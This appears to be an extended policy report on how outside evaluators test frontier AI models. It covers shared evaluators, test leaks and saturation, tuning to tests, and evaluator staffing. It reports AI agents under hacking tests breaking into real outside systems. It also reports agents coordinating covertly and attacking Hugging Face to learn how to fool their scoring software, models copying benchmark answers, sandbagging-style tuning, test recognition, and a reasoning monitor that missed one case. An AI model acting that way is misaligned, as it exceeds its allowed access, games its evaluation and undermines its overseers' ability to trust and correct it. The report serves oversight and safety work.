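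Sampling is a poor way to find something that occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had picked 1% of those runs at random and read them perfectly, it would have had about a 6% chance of finding any of the six. A 10% sample would have raised the chance to about 47%. A program that searches every run for one telling sign, such as a connection to an outside address, is much more likely to find such a fault than a careful reader with a small sample.

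OpenAI hasn't published a comparable list of its omissions. It promised to review how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope with outside partners, decides on internet access, and sets rules for monitoring and stopping the tests. Meta reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, but only after the intrusion.

Irregular argued in its defence that hacking tests are hard to monitor because they are full of behaviour that looks like an attack, and ordinary security software flags nearly all of it. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied in The Record that the company should have solved this before selling its services. Elze has the better case, at least for tests meant to run offline, because detecting that a supposedly disconnected machine is exchanging data with the internet doesn't require judging whether an attack is legitimate.

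A fault in a shared environment exposes every client, but the damage also depends partly on how each client's model behaves. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, in which its models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation in September after finding that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

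### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose four developers each hire a different evaluator, and each evaluator independently has a 5% chance of using a faulty environment. The chance that at least one developer's evaluation uses a faulty environment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, and the chance that all four do is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If all four developers instead hire the same evaluator and it uses one environment for everybody, there is a 5% chance that the fault affects all of them and a 95% chance that it affects none.

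| | Four separate evaluators | One shared evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer affected | 18.5% | 5% |
| Two or more affected | 1.4% | 5% |
| All four affected | 0.0006% | 5% |
| Average number affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average is the same because each developer still faces a 5% risk, but sharing an evaluator makes bad years rarer and much worse. Four separate evaluators running the same flawed test package would have the same effect as one shared evaluator.

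When four developers share an evaluator, a failure that affects all of them can do more than four times the harm of a failure that affects one. If each developer had a separate evaluator and one failed, the other three developers would still have sound results, and their evaluators could take over the fourth developer's tests. After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and Irregular paused the evaluations involved. If a similar fault appeared just before several releases, the developers would have to delay them or go ahead with less testing.

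Sharing an evaluator also has a benefit: there are fewer faults to find. In the example, separate evaluators produce an average of 0.2 faulty environments and a shared one produces 0.05, and a single repair fixes the shared environment for everybody. Developers benefited from sharing in the Irregular case too. Anthropic's search led to warnings for three other developers within days, and at least two of them, Meta and Google, learned from Irregular of intrusions they hadn't reported finding themselves. But the warnings came late. The earliest known incident was in January, and nobody looked until the unrelated break-in at Hugging Face prompted them to.

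A shared evaluator can also afford better checks, since four clients pay for one environment. If this cuts the chance of a fault from 5% to 2%, the average number of developers affected falls from 0.2 to 0.08, and sharing is the better choice unless a simultaneous failure is more than about ten times as harmful as a single one. If the evaluator spends no more on checking than a separate one would, that threshold drops to four times. The case for a shared evaluator therefore depends heavily on whether it spends the savings on checking its work. Irregular had little time for such checks because its turnaround was two or three days.

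### When the mistake is a missed danger

If an evaluator mistakenly leaves an internet connection open, victims and logs eventually provide evidence of the error. But if it overlooks a dangerous ability, there may be no sign of the mistake until somebody uses the model to do harm. The usual remedy is to add a second evaluator, and how much this helps depends on how different it is from the first.

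Suppose that each of two evaluators misses a certain dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But two evaluators who use the same harness, have the same four days and read the same information from the developer will tend to fail on the same models. Correlation measures this tendency, with 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for mistakes that always coincide. If each evaluator misses with probability *p* and the correlation is *r*, then

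chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If the correlation is 0.5, the probability that both evaluators miss the ability is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%, three times what it would be if they were independent. When the first evaluator misses the ability, the second also misses it 60% of the time. If the correlation is 1, the dangerous ability goes undetected 20% of the time, the same as with only one evaluator.

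Nobody has measured this correlation for AI evaluators, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Anthropic found an example of how such mistakes can become linked when it tested whether a monitoring program that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught its first three incidents. The program caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The program had relied on the same reasoning that accompanied the model's mistake. That reasoning could not have misled a program that looked only at where the network traffic went.

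A second evaluator therefore needs its own environment, harness, and approach to eliciting a model's abilities. A regulator could require one evaluator to run the approved test and another to try to disprove the same safety claim by any method it chooses.

Using a second evaluator has drawbacks besides the extra fee. If either evaluator can stop a release and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, independently of the other, about 10% of harmless models get stopped. Hacking tests pose a more awkward problem, because a second evaluator means a second environment that may leak. If each environment has an independent 5% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty rises to about 10%.

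This is a realistic possibility, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had trouble with two evaluators that summer. AISI began a hacking test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, so that models could download tools as a real attacker would. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's model. Martin describes AISI's findings about Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the same week. AISI said one possible cause was that the instructions didn't explain how the models were allowed to use the internet. The two evaluators set up their tests differently, but in both tests models from more than one developer acted against real systems.

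For the most dangerous tests, a second evaluator may do more good by examining the first one's work than by running another round of attacks. It can inspect the test environment beforehand and read the transcripts and network records afterwards. METR has agreed to do something like this for Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. But this agreement came after the damage, and a routine inspection in January would have been much more useful.

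### Checks by the developer

Developers know which model they are handing over and which safeguards they have removed, so they are well placed to insist on precautions. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to block internet access from the test environment by default, and to verify before every evaluation that it is blocked. It also asks them to have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision, and to confirm that the task can be solved, since a model that can't reach its proper target often looks for another.

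The prompt has to state what the model may and may not touch, and phrase those limits as instructions. If a technician leaves a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may encourage the model to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. A monitor configured with the same limits must watch the run and, if the model exceeds them, alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, although it tested them itself. It had resumed outside hacking tests under these conditions by the end of August.

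A rule written by one of an evaluator's four clients covers only that client's runs. Anthropic can insist on a check before its own runs, but it can't see whether Irregular does the same for Meta. The four developers could also set different requirements, which would give a small team more settings to get wrong under time pressure. A common set of containment rules would avoid this, but clients would still need to check the environment themselves. If each assumed that another had done so, the environment might get less scrutiny than it would with a single client.

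### Who has to be told

When someone finds a fault in a shared evaluator, every developer it serves can benefit from the fix only if they all hear about the fault quickly. In July they mostly did. Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday and told Irregular on the Monday, and Irregular told OpenAI on the Wednesday. AISI was slower to tell OpenAI about its own incident. It detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not inform the company until 3 August. AISI then published a technical report that named the models, gave the number of incidents and the times of detection, and committed the institute to an independent review, whereas Irregular told the public very little.

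An evaluator that learns of a fault in its environment should tell its clients before anyone else, because they may be using the same environment that day. It can warn them without naming the client that found the problem or the model involved, since it only has to say that its environment has a fault and that they should stop using it. Even the weekend between Anthropic's discovery and its call to Irregular was a risk, because another developer could have been running tests on the same machines.

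Whichever public body oversees the evaluator needs a fuller report with dates, the number of runs, the systems reached and the clients affected. It can then compile totals across all the developers, which no single developer could provide, and decide whether to suspend the evaluator or withdraw the test. Irregular's customers have shown little sign of punishing it. Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. According to The Record, neither Irregular nor its customers have said publicly whether they notified any regulator.

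The organisations that the models broke into had not agreed to any of this. The first two that Anthropic reached learned about the intrusions only because the company told them. In its account, Irregular says that the people affected were notified, but not who told them or when. A duty to notify victims should specify who is responsible, or the evaluator and the developer may each leave it to the other.

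The European Union's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Read narrowly, OpenAI's proposal might not cover a case like Irregular's, where the connection was open and the models had no control to circumvent. A duty to report any unauthorised access to outside systems during a test would avoid arguments about how the model gained it.

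The Next Web also points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that Anthropic's search shows how much work it can take to find out. Because a company that never looks for incidents has none to report, the duty to notify needs to come with a duty to search. Once an evaluator finds a fault in one client's tests, it should have to check every other client's runs in the same environment, going back to the day the environment was first used, and report the results even if it finds nothing.

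## How long does an approved test stay valid?

Even when evaluators run an approved test correctly in a sealed environment, its results become less informative over time. Models may start to score near the maximum, the answers may leak into their training data, developers may tune models to do well on the test, models may recognise it as a test, or someone may find errors in it. Distributing the test widely makes most of these problems worse, though it also lets more users spot errors.

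Most published figures on how long tests stay valid come from capability benchmarks, which measure skills such as maths and programming. Less has been published about safety tests, partly because evaluators keep the tasks secret. Benchmarks are therefore the best available guide to how quickly tests lose validity, but they can be misleading about safety tests in ways that depend on what the test measures.

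### Reaching the ceiling

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath Tier 4 to resist saturation, in which the best models all score near the maximum. Its 50 research-level maths problems came mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. At the launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

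Early scores gave little warning of this. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, up from a previous best of 19%, and a regulator who saw those figures might have expected the test to stay valid for years. Three later models scored 83%, 90% and 98% on a corrected version of the test, so some of the jump may come from the corrections.

Hacking tests are also becoming too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's suite of 228 tasks still has some difficult ones, but only five take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. If a model solves three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 15% to 95%. METR can therefore tell that a strong model's time horizon is long, but not how long.

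Harder tests cost more. Someone asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, with serious software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would put real systems at risk.

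Distributing a test widely has little effect on when models become able to do its tasks. But if every developer relies on the same approved test, it stops being useful to all of them at once, though they can share the cost of the next one.

### Leaks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model reads a report of a problem and has to fix the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions word for word. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

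GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the scoring software required an option that the instructions never mentioned. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes.

The usual defence is to keep the test secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy from developers for this reason. But secrecy only keeps the questions and answers themselves out of the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe four other routes:

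- The model has read the material behind the question, such as the published case reports from which somebody wrote a private genetics test.
- The model's training ended after the event it is supposed to predict, so it remembers the outcome.
- The question is new, but its pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- The model finds the answer during the test, in a leftover file, on the web or by breaking out of the test environment.

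Models have found answers in this last way on well-known benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a model seems to have skipped much of the work on one problem by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. Such leaks happen in particular runs, so a regulator can't rule them out when it approves a test, and each evaluator has to check its own transcripts.

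*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that existing leak-detection methods look for past leaks and can't certify that a test will stay clean either.

Suppose each organisation that holds a test has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. If a government institute tests one developer's models itself, and the developer can read the questions in its server logs, there are two holders and a 4% chance of a leak. With the institute, four evaluators and four developers, there are nine holders and the chance is about 17%.

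### Tuning to the test

A developer can raise a model's score without seeing the questions by training it on many similar tasks. This may make the model more capable, or only better at that kind of question. Evaluators can test for this by writing a new test that closely matches the old one. *SHELF* (2026) notes that accuracy fell by up to eight points on GSM1k, a new set of questions modelled on the school maths test GSM8K. The drop doesn't show whether the models had seen the old questions or had only practised on similar ones. Angulo and colleagues suggest an easier check, in which evaluators change names and numbers or add irrelevant details and see whether the score changes.

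*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists intentional training on test questions as a common way for tests to leak into training data. Amin Karbasi, a vice-president at Cisco, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. High scores can also come from good models, so they don't prove that companies trained on the test.

A good benchmark score brings publicity, but an approved safety test may decide whether a company can sell its product, so developers have a stronger reason to tune their models for it. On a test of dangerous abilities the company wants a low score, so it could train the model to refuse or fail the test's tasks while leaving the ability intact. This can happen without a plan to cheat, because a team told to reduce the score will naturally train the model on examples that look like the test. The more widely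 people use one test, the more a developer gains from each hour spent tuning for it.

### Recognising a test

Models are now fairly good at telling a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

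These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model that judged the conversations rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, which changed some rankings. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

Evaluators often search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model suspects nothing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the internal activity of six open models could be used to distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of suspicion.

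The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of dangerous tasks that needed a single response and 6% of those that the model carried out step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. But the episodes that aroused suspicion may have been the more obviously dangerous ones, and the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

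*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes similarly mixed results from earlier studies. Inserting or deleting a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly in one study but had little effect on its answers in another.

Wide distribution may make a test easier for models to recognise, because it produces more guides, reports and discussions that describe the test's format. The same review cites evidence that models which learn in training how people design tests can score as safer, even if they never mention being tested. Detailed public reports help other evaluators repeat a test, but models later trained on those reports may learn to recognise it.

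Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have access to models' internal workings for this reason. That access would help them detect when a model recognizes a test, but they would still have to work out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

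### Discovering errors

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while using the test, QbitAI reports. Epoch then used two AI models to screen the problems and had mathematicians check each suspect one. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the results published in June showed errors in 42% of all problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Experts had written and vetted these problems, and some had been in use since late 2024.

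Errors in a test can look like a limit on what models can do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated in October 2025 that models could solve fewer than 70% of the problems, even with many attempts. Epoch didn't yet know how many problems were faulty, so faulty problems may have accounted for part of that limit.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review every task. After progress slowed, it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Most often, the scoring software rejected correct solutions because they didn't match details that the instructions had left out. The flawed tasks made up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every task except those would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

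OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, including some with scoring so lax that incomplete fixes passed. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from sound ones, so at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks.

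More users find more errors, but somebody still has to fix them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent check of the whole test, which concluded that 15% to 24% of it was unsolvable. The maintainers were told but did not reply. Secret safety tests have fewer users, so their errors may go unnoticed for longer. Stronger models may partly make up for this, since OpenAI now finds them useful for checking tests in detail.

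### How safety tests differ

A benchmark that is no longer valid usually produces a misleading ranking. A safety test that is no longer valid can make a dangerous model look safe or a safe model look dangerous, and which error is more likely depends on what the test measures.

| Problem | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of behaviour, such as honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Every strong model fails, and the test can't show how far beyond the pass mark each one is | Every model passes, and the test can't show which ones still misbehave elsewhere |
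| Leak | The model may look more dangerous than it is | The model may look safer because it has learned the expected answers |
| Tuning | The model may look safer because it has learned to fail these tasks | The model may look safer because it has practised these situations |
| Recognition | The model may hide its ability | The model may behave better than usual, or worse if it thinks nothing is at stake |
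| Errors | Scoring that rejects correct solutions makes the model look safer | The model may look safer or less safe, depending on the error |

Saturation is therefore less of a problem for some safety tests than the maths scores suggest. A test that only has to detect whether a model can break into a network remains valid when every model succeeds, although the regulator then needs other tests, such as tests of the safeguards around that ability. The 14-month life of FrontierMath Tier 4 also doesn't predict how long an honesty test will last, because an honesty test may fail long before saturation matters if models recognise it.

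### How approval uses up a test's life

Suppose a test remains useful for 14 months after its designers finish it. If approval takes nine months and each developer then needs two months to install it, three months of use remain, or about a fifth of the test's useful life.

That assumes all developers install the test at the same time. If one evaluator installs it for four developers in turn, the first gets three months of valid use and the second gets one. The third and fourth get none, because the third installation ends in month 15, after the test has become useless. If all the developers installed the test together, cutting the approval time from nine months to three would give each of them nine months of valid use.

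The nine-month review time is an assumption, but a shorter review could still be too slow. Model scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. If a regulator had begun a nine-month review of that test at the start of the rise, models would already have been close to the maximum score by the time the regulator approved it.

### Replacing a test

Designers should start work on a replacement while the current test is still valid, ideally as soon as a regulator approves that test. Every version needs a number, and evaluators have to report that number with every result. Otherwise a reader who sees two FrontierMath scores can't tell whether one includes the faulty problems.

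Approval should end on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it, so that someone has to review the test. Events such as a leak or a score near the maximum should trigger an earlier review. The AI Security Institute suggests retesting a model when it exceeds the previous best, gains new tools or becomes more capable through outside research. Any of these would also be a good reason to check whether the test is still hard enough. If no replacement is ready on the expiry date, the regulator could keep the old version in use with a public warning about its weaknesses.

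The institute that wrote the test should hold back some tasks so it can check whether a developer's models do better on the tasks the developer has. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring in the original version, and Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of those it didn't, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. Epoch says the gap for GPT-5.4 Pro isn't statistically significant, and the two sets may differ in difficulty, but neither result suggests that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. Once an evaluator uses the reserve tasks, a developer may be able to read them in its logs, so the institute has to keep writing new ones.

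A new version of the test could go to one developer and one evaluator a few weeks before the rest. They would find missing files and ambiguous instructions while only one company's results were at risk. In the earlier example, a one-month trial would reduce the three months of valid use to two, unless it took place during the approval period. The developer that goes first also sees the test early, so developers should take turns going first.

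Small repairs, such as adding a missing file, should not have to wait nine months for permission. The regulator could allow them within days if known models' scores stay within a stated range of their reference results. New tasks or a new pass mark would still need a full review. After each small change, scores should also stay within range of those from the last fully reviewed version, because ten changes of one point each could otherwise add up to ten points without a review.

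When a version of a test is found to be faulty, the regulator should be able to recall it and have evaluators retest the affected models. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a similar correction by Epoch AI in January 2026. One problem had faulty scoring software, so Epoch could re-score the saved answers. Another had a mistake in the question, so Epoch gave the corrected question to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier.

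When a safety test has faulty tasks, the models most in need of retesting are those that scored near the pass mark. If three of 40 equally weighted tasks are faulty, they can change a score by at most 7.5 percentage points, so models further than that from the mark will get the same verdict. The regulator also needs a rule for the time between a warning that a test is faulty and the release of a corrected version. FrontierMath's users knew for about a month that many of its problems were probably wrong, which would have been much more serious if a product's release had depended on the score.

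### Approving an outcome instead

A regulator could avoid much of this work by specifying what evaluators must find out instead of approving a particular test. For example, it might require them to determine whether a model can break into a defended company network without human help, and let them choose the method. Evaluators could then replace a leaked task at once, and developers would find it harder to tune a model to the tasks, which would keep changing. Evaluators could also fit their methods to each model. A fixed package can't fully do this because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, some ways of drawing out abilities need repeated adjustment for each model.

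The drawback is that evaluators might measure different things, and a developer would have good reason to choose the one whose network was hardest to break into. Each private test would also have fewer users to find its errors. And the regulator would have to judge many unfamiliar methods instead of one, and decide whether an evaluator's methods were so obsolete that it should lose its licence.

For dangerous abilities, approving the outcome makes more sense, with a small fixed test kept alongside for comparing evaluators. That test could be simpler and easier to replace, since no developer's release would depend on it alone. For a narrow safeguard, such as refusing a defined set of requests, a fixed test whose questions change often may be enough.

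### Comparing old and new versions

The strongest reason to keep a test unchanged is that every change makes trends harder to see. If a model scores 55 on one version of the test and its successor scores 40 on the next version, readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the questions. Regulators need trends to judge whether their rules are working.

Evaluators can keep old and new results comparable by running both versions of a test on several of the same models. If those models score about ten points lower on the new version, readers can allow for the difference. Epoch rescored a selection of older models on the corrected FrontierMath. Their scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts.

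This only works if both versions still give different models different scores. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) introduces a successor of 68 maths problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there were initially no known solutions to leak. But when *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reported results for five models, GPT-6 Astra had scored 3% and the other four zero. Evaluators can't convert scores between two tests when models score near the maximum on one and near the minimum on the other. They have to introduce a new version while models still get middling scores on the old one, and include some tasks that those models can already do.

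## Are there enough evaluators to test on time?

The organisations that test frontier models can examine a few companies closely, but they can't examine every important release in depth before it comes out. In late 2026 they had far more money than two years earlier, but they still had few people, and developers and governments were asking them to do more.

### Money and people

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Its staff has grown much more slowly. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person organisation in April, and CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October.

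Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that the problem is talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at the time. Even at that salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, before other costs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring more positively and mentions recruits from top PhD programmes. But some of the new full-time staff were already working for METR as contractors, so its capacity has probably grown less than its headcount.

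CNBC reports that Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But Vals AI builds benchmarks for professional tasks, so its growth adds few people who can test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Evaluators also have other work. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations had become the company's second research priority, behind studying how scheming might arise in future models. Apollo was also building a commercial product that monitors coding agents and opening an office in Washington. Besides its London staff, it had three people in San Francisco and hoped to have more than ten there by the end of the year. A regulator that counts organisations, or even employees, will overestimate how many people are available for testing.

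Large consultancies could add staff faster. Anthropic has hired Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. Accenture has many more people than METR, but probably few of them have tried to get a frontier model to show dangerous abilities.

### What one assessment takes

According to METR's list of its work, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses, so one or two skilled people can do useful work in under a month if the question is narrow.

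Broader questions take much longer. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had not crossed its threshold for AI-assisted research, which is AI speeding up its work enough to make two years of progress in one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that METR spent 11 weeks checking that claim with internal data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's embedded assessment at OpenAI will take six people four months and examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers.

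| Assessment | People | Time | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, published March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security systems |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published October 2026 | 2 | Three weeks | The internal monitoring system |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, published August 2026 | 3 | Six days on site | Seven questions about one incident |
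| METR at Anthropic, published November 2026 | Not stated | 11 weeks | One claim about AI-assisted research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 | Four months | Four claims about covert subversion |

Apollo's assignment at one developer comes to 24 person-months. METR has placed six employees at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They make up at least 12% of METR's full-time staff and a larger share of its researchers.

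METR published about ten assessments and reviews in roughly the first ten months of 2026, including the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation. Only two evaluated a particular model before its release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Six of the ten concerned only Anthropic, three concerned only OpenAI, and Google and Meta appeared only in the Frontier Risk Report, which also covered Anthropic and OpenAI. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports two to three months after each report came out.

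### How much testing is needed

The number of developers that need testing depends on the thresholds set by law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Only a few companies meet both conditions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

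In 2025, METR listed eight companies with published frontier safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR has worked with five of them on pilot risk assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses a wider definition, counting a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A small company could therefore need an audit as soon as its system came within a year of the best.

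Each developer also needs frequent testing. OpenAI alone released at least four numbered models in 2026, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra. Brundage and colleagues want regular company-wide examinations, further reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automatic monitoring in between. They point out that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

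Governments have added to the demand for testers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which federal agencies test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. It also says the EU's AI Office was due to gain binding enforcement powers over frontier AI that August. Neither step requires developers to hire outside evaluators, but agencies that need skilled testers recruit from the same small group of people as those evaluators, or contract with the evaluators themselves. METR already gives the AI Office technical help.

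Some evaluators want testing to start well before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a smart model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training. A training run can last months and produce many versions of a model, so testing it takes evaluators much longer than testing only the finished model.

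Incidents create further work that nobody can schedule. ITPro also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Most were presumably simpler than that attack. But if each took the same 18 person-days on site, investigating all 80 would take 1,440 person-days, more than six years of work for one person.

### Days instead of weeks

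Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they used to get weeks to study a model before release and now get days. They often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and there is a cap on how much text it will process. They soon hit the cap and can't run large tests in the time they have. The tests also need more computing power as models take on longer tasks.

Hiring more evaluators wouldn't solve this by itself. If four evaluators share one capped connection equally and a fifth joins, each gets a fifth less. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all feel like results of one underlying problem, that companies give access voluntarily. On this view, much of the shortage is of access, and a law could relieve it without training more evaluators, by setting a minimum testing period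 and computing allowance.

Chan's explanation fits the testing periods better than it fits METR's hiring. A developer can give an evaluator 20 more days by delaying a release, but it can't supply another experienced biologist. If all developers granted longer access, the staff shortage would get worse, because each assessment would occupy a team for longer and the same teams could serve fewer clients.

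### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an unusually well-resourced team can do in a few days, and what it has to leave undone. It covers an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running hacking tests with tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it.

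METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation on 29 July, and three people arrived that evening, two from METR and one Redwood Research employee under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, in early and mid-August, for a total of six days.

They had far more material than three people could read. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If each were only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and 65 working years for all of them.

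The investigators gave most of the transcript reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI also raised the cap on their use of the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. At two million tokens a transcript, one pass through the set would take 65 minutes under the original cap and about six and a half minutes under the last one. Investigators need many passes because each answer raises new questions.

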